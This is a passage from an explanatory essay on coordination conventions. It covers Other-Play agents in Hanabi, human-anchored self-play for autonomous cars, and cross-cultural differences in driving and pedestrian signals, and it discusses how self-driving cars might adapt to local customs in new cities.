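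This works only for options that are interchangeable. Reversing and staying put are not, because one lowers the score more than the other, so Other-Play never swaps them. A car that reversed when it was about to go would also average 0.95, and separately trained cars could still choose opposite meanings, unless the room that reversing makes leads them all to the same one. Hu and colleagues met this problem in Hanabi, where one of their Other-Play agents used hints of every color to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

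*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to use number hints instead. An agent points out the number of a playable card, and its partner often plays the card without knowing its color. The researchers found it hard to get an equivalent convention based on colors until they rewarded agents extra for color hints. Other-Play therefore removes one kind of accident, but its agents still form a convention, which a stranger has a better chance of guessing.

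### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues also tested their agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent, knowing nothing about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. When two people played the same deck, one with each agent, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 cases and worse in 3.

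The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but less than half that with people. A signal that works between separately trained agents can still mean nothing to a person. People played only one game, which gave them little chance to learn how their partner used hints, so these scores describe a first encounter.

An alternative is to learn from people directly. Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Micah Carroll and others used data on human behavior to build a model of a human partner, then trained an agent to respond well to it. The study used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) credits it with establishing the practice of replacing human partners with programs that imitate people. Such programs make testing cheaper, but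 an agent can adapt only to the conventions those programs reproduce.

Fukushima and Puphal found a way to compare human and machine conventions without having humans and machines play together. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculate the chance that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If plays with a 30 percent predicted failure rate fail only 5 percent of the time, the gap is 25 percentage points, and the players probably got information that the hints did not literally contain.

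They compared 425 human games with games played by agents trained at five levels. Level 1 learned to take past actions literally, and each later level learned to interpret a partner from the level below. The gap was 1.6 points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5 and 26.2 for people. In the situations where people and agents used similar conventions, people were no closer to level 5 than to level 2, as far as the data could show. Most of the remaining difference came from hints about one card that meant the partner should play another. After color hints of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5.

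Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because the level 5 agents scored 24.16 on average and the people 18.52. The agents' system worked very well without something these people relied on. However, the people came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. A second collection of 1,858 games showed almost the same pattern (r = 0.97), but it came from the same community. Someone who learned Hanabi at home might understand an indirect hint no better than the agents did, so "human conventions" is too broad a name for what the study measured.

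In another test, the researchers prevented level 5 agents from playing a card in one of the situations where they relied on convention. The score fell barely more than when the researchers blocked equally frequent plays at random, because the agents partly shifted to other conventions. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the 0.77 expected from adding the separate losses. Partners who share most of a system can apparently do without one signal, but a machine in a new city may find that several of its signals fail together.

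### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Driving researchers have tried to keep self-play from drifting into private conventions by adding a little human data. Cornelisse and colleagues, whose pure self-play cars caused collisions in 2.1 percent of tests among recorded human traffic, first trained a small network to imitate human drivers. They then trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator $\tau$:

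$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Suppose the imitator brakes 90 percent of the time in some situation. The penalty there is $\lambda$ times 0.53 bits for a policy that brakes half the time, and $\lambda$ times 2.5 bits for one that brakes only 10 percent of the time. The car can still depart from human habits if that earns enough reward.

Thirty minutes of human driving reduced the rate of at-fault collisions to 0.7 percent, and three hours reduced it to 0.6 percent. Thirty hours brought no further improvement. Ten minutes was too little, because although at-fault collisions fell to 1.4 percent, collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7 to 3.9 percent. The anchored cars also left the road in about 1.4 percent of tests, compared with 0.6 percent for the pure self-play cars.

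The human data mainly changed the cars' timing. Without it, the cars deviated from the recorded drivers by 13.3 meters along the direction of travel but only 2.4 meters sideways. They followed roughly the human route but drove much too fast. With human data, the deviations fell to 5.6 and 1.3 meters, and the cars kept larger distances and yielded more at intersections. Timing matters for signals because people often understand what a car will do but misjudge when it will do it.

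*SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small imitator with a large model of human driving, which gives the cars a human-like standard to follow during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues' results suggest that much less data can be enough, at least among recorded drivers from the same dataset. But on the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, their anchored cars were at fault in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of tests. The other drivers were recordings, so the tests don't show whether people would understand these cars.

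### What changes at the border

Drivers in different countries clearly do use different signals. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*, collected examples from published studies, blogs and experts. Two quick flashes of a car's lights have several reported meanings:

| Country | Reported meaning of a double flash |
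|---|---|
| Hungary | Thanks, or "I am yielding" |
| Germany | "I am about to overtake or merge" |
| Italy | A warning |
| China | Often a warning, for example of an obstacle ahead |
| Japan | Often an apology or thanks |

A Hungarian driver who flashes their headlights to let someone through could seem to a German driver to be claiming the road. Drivers in the Nordic countries rarely honk and may legally do so only as a warning, while in India honking is very common and can express anger or simply be sociable. Customs also differ within countries. Dong and colleagues contrast New York, where drivers set off promptly at a green light and honk at those who don't, with rural Vermont, where they wait a moment.

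The review is better evidence that such differences exist than it is for any particular difference. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that scientific studies of light signals and gestures are very scarce, and several of their sources on honking are travel articles and personal blogs. Their claim that Japanese drivers say thanks with the shaka, a Hawaiian gesture, is doubtful.

Movement seems to vary less, or at least differently. Barry Brown's list of the elements drivers use to negotiate (gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping) draws on video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. Brown told Stockholm University that driving slowly or quickly to show one's intentions is a fundamental driving skill. The same elements recur in very different traffic, which suggests that not all of a machine's movements will need adapting for each country. But drivers who share these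 elements can still have different habits. Dong and colleagues describe drivers in Italy and Greece as keeping closer together and changing lanes more freely than those in the United States and Australia, so a gap that looks like an offer in one place may be an ordinary following distance in another.

Dong and colleagues summarize a comparison of Germany and the United Kingdom that shows how the country can matter. When a car joins a motorway in the UK, drivers mostly expect it to accelerate, and slowing down comes second. In Germany, slowing down is clearly the preferred behavior. Accelerating probably conveys much the same thing in both countries, that the car will merge ahead, but the maneuver people expect differs. The joining car can speed up and go first or slow down and merge behind, and either works if the driver already on the motorway expects it.

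Customs about who gives way also differ. According to Dong and colleagues, drivers on a main road in China commonly slow down to let others join from a side road, even though they have the right of way, while North American drivers seldom do. A Chinese driver on the side road may therefore take slight braking as a sign that the other car is starting to give way. A North American driver, who expects fewer cars to yield, may need to see much more braking before believing that the other car will wait.

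### The same car in Alcalá and Sydney

In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues ran the same virtual-reality experiment with fifteen people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and fifteen in Sydney. Participants stood with their backs to a virtual crosswalk, turned around when an automated car was 30 meters away, and crossed when they thought it was safe.

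The car approached in one of three ways, starting to brake at the same place each time. It drove at 18 km/h and braked gently to a stop, drove at 30 km/h and braked hard to a stop, or drove at 30 km/h and braked so gently that it stopped only after passing the crosswalk. Other virtual pedestrians waited until the car had stopped, stepped out near the end of its braking, or crossed before it had begun to brake. In each of the nine combinations, the researchers measured how far away the car was when the participant entered its lane.

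In both cities, people entered the road when the car was farthest away if it approached slowly and braked gently, nearer if it approached fast and braked hard, and nearest if it approached fast and failed to yield. This order held in every comparison, whatever the other pedestrians did. The slow car would have been farther away after any given time, which explains part of the difference. But the two fast approaches were identical until the braking began, so people in both cities must have responded to what the car did in its last few meters.

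The Spanish participants generally entered the road earlier than the Australians. In six of the nine situations, the car was significantly farther away when they did so, using a lenient significance threshold of 10 percent. Martín Serrano and colleagues conclude that the Spanish participants took more risks, because they committed to crossing before it was clear that the car would stop. The Australians tended to wait for a clear indication. The Spanish participants also went earlier when people around them did, even when the car did not yield, while the Australians followed others only when the car braked gently.

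Calling those participants "more daring" assumes that they couldn't have got out of the way, because being farther from a moving car is not a risk in itself. The samples were also small, and 60 percent of the Sydney participants were of Asian origin, so the comparison isn't simply between Spanish and Australian culture. The researchers used a different headset in each country, which could have affected how far away the car looked. The agreement between the cities is more convincing than the difference because it appeared despite these sources of variation.

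Pedestrians can also influence each other more in some countries than in others. Martín Serrano and colleagues cite research in which Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as French ones to be influenced by others when crossing at a red light. When a car slows for one person, whether the rest of a group also starts to cross may therefore depend on the city.

### A new place is more than a new culture

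When a signal fails in a new city, the cause may be the local culture, but it may also be a difference in the roads, the people or the other vehicles. The 2016 researchers, for example, changed the context but not the culture when they applied a model learned from highway driving to a four-way stop.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a simulated driving policy trained to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in Singapore. It reached its destination in only 42 percent of tests. Most failures came from leaving the road, which happened in 36 percent of tests. In about 20 percent, it ran out of time without crashing or leaving the road. Only 4 percent involved a collision.

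Some of these failures did involve a convention. Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right. In one test of transfer in the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on within four seconds. This is a clear case of an arbitrary convention that fails abroad, but it is among the easiest to correct because every map records the rule, unlike customs about who gives way when the law is unclear. The main tests could provide little evidence about those customs because the same policy controlled every moving car.

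Age and disability can change how a person responds to a car, even if she understands what it is doing. Crossing a lane 3.5 meters wide takes 2.5 seconds at 1.4 meters per second and 5 seconds at half that speed, so a slow walker may see that a car is making room for her and still have good reason to stay where she is. Most of the driving and crossing experiments described earlier used participants in their twenties or early thirties, so they provide little evidence about slow walkers. A blind pedestrian may get no information from a slight change in the car's speed.

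Whether a convention carries over also depends on the machine's body. People can tell when a car is reversing because it has a front, but a round cleaning robot may have no obvious one, so backing away would look the same as driving off. *But where are you going* combines five studies at a large warehouse, where workers were most concerned with how robots moved. They wanted the robots to move consistently, keep their distance, give people priority and show when they had sensed someone. The same behaviour would also suit a pavement. But the workers meet the same robots on every shift and can learn how they move, which a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't do.

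Finally, a signal's meaning can shift as more machines join the traffic, even if the people and their culture stay the same. Suppose human drivers who reverse at an intersection are yielding 95 percent of the time, and machines that reverse only 60 percent. The driver in the crossroads game can't tell them apart, and she needs to be 83 percent sure the other car is yielding before she goes. Once more than a third of the reversing cars are machines, the chance that a reversing car is yielding falls below that threshold, and she should wait.

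### What it costs to adapt

The usual way to prepare a car for a new city is to record local drivers and retrain it on the recordings. Wang and colleagues cite an April 2025 Reuters report that Waymo would begin collecting data in Tokyo with people at the wheel. They also cite experience at Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, that a large model can drive in unfamiliar cities that resemble those in its training data, but needs local recordings where traffic is distinctly different. Collecting these is slow and expensive. The thirty minutes of recordings that Cornelisse and colleagues used might not be enough for a new city. They tested their cars on other recordings from the same dataset, and half an hour in a new city might include very few standoffs at an intersection, and perhaps none that local drivers resolve in an unusual way.

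Wang and colleagues' method uses no local recordings. It continues training the Boston policy by self-play on a map of Singapore, with local speed limits and traffic density and the same kind of penalty for departing from human driving. Success rose from 42 percent to roughly 90 percent. Imitating drivers in 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios, about eight hours of recordings, achieved only 55 percent. Adding those recordings to the self-play helped only modestly. The training took 72 hours on a single high-end chip.

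However, that penalty is based on human drivers in Boston. Unless the map or the reward favors a change, the method preserves Boston's driving habits, including any about when to push ahead and when to give way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps do not capture local driving culture and that their measure of realism doesn't directly assess horn use or courtesy gestures. Their method is therefore an efficient way to learn a city's roads, but it is not designed to learn local driving customs.

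A car could also learn the local convention after it arrives. Hu and colleagues mention earlier methods that use a small amount of partners' observed behavior to steer self-play toward the convention those partners already follow. In principle this can be quick. Suppose that 80 percent of drivers go after a reversal in towns where it means "you go", and 10 percent do in towns where it means "I am going". A car that starts out undecided becomes 89 percent sure of the first meaning after one driver goes. If that driver waits instead, the car becomes 82 percent sure of the second.

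However, the car has to use a signal before there is evidence of how people will interpret it, and real drivers bear the consequences. It may also learn the wrong lesson from their responses, since a driver who waits may have been looking elsewhere. A car that adapts to whatever people do can learn from a few pushy drivers to always give way.

Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed a method that needs no knowledge of the town. Their car copies the drivers around it whenever they agree with one another:

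$$R = R_{\text{own}} - \beta \sum_{i,j} \frac{d(\mu_{ij}, \psi_i)}{\sigma_{ij}^2}$$

$R_{\text{own}}$ is the car's ordinary reward. The index $i$ stands for a feature of driving, such as speed or direction, and $j$ for a group, such as the cars in the same lane. $\mu_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ij}^2$ are the group's mean and variance, $\psi_i$ is the car's own value, $d$ is the distance between that value and the group's mean, and $\beta$ is a weight. If three nearby cars drive at 69, 70 and 71 mph, the variance is 1, and a car doing 65 gets a penalty of 5. If they drive at 60, 70 and 80, the mean is the same but the variance is 100, so the penalty is only 0.05 and their speeds have little effect on the car.

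In simulation, the copying car swerved around a stalled vehicle it could not see, because every driver ahead had swerved. It also moved over for an ambulance, although it had no rule for doing so. But it drove above the speed limit when the others did, and when three cars ahead happened to leave the highway, it took the exit too, though its destination was straight ahead. People who watched these scenes on video still generally preferred it. A second study left out the stalled car, so that safety mattered less. Among only about a dozen people, 83 percent would rather ride in the copying car and 91 percent would rather share the road with it.

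Copying works best for things everyone does at once, such as driving at a certain speed. At a four-way stop, each driver does something different depending on whose turn it is, so there may be nobody to copy. Copying would also teach the car how local drivers move, but not how they respond to a machine. Landolfi and Dragan point out that the method is temporary, since there may eventually be few human drivers left to follow. Before then, cars from the same fleet might start copying one another.

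Designers can also rely on physically anchored movements, such as braking early or staying well back. These need no local code, and the common pattern in Alcalá and Sydney suggests that people in different places respond to them in broadly similar ways. The drawback is mostly lost time, because the car has to give up space or speed to be understood. Such movements can also convey only a few messages. A car may let someone in by leaving a gap, but it can't use the gap to thank her or warn her about an obstacle.

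Even when a car's movement is clear, people can still respond to it at different times. By the time a car reaches its planned stop two meters before a crosswalk, pedestrians in Sydney may still be waiting, while those in Alcalá may already be in the road. Where drivers are used to small gaps, another car may take the space that a car leaves when it hangs back to let someone cross.
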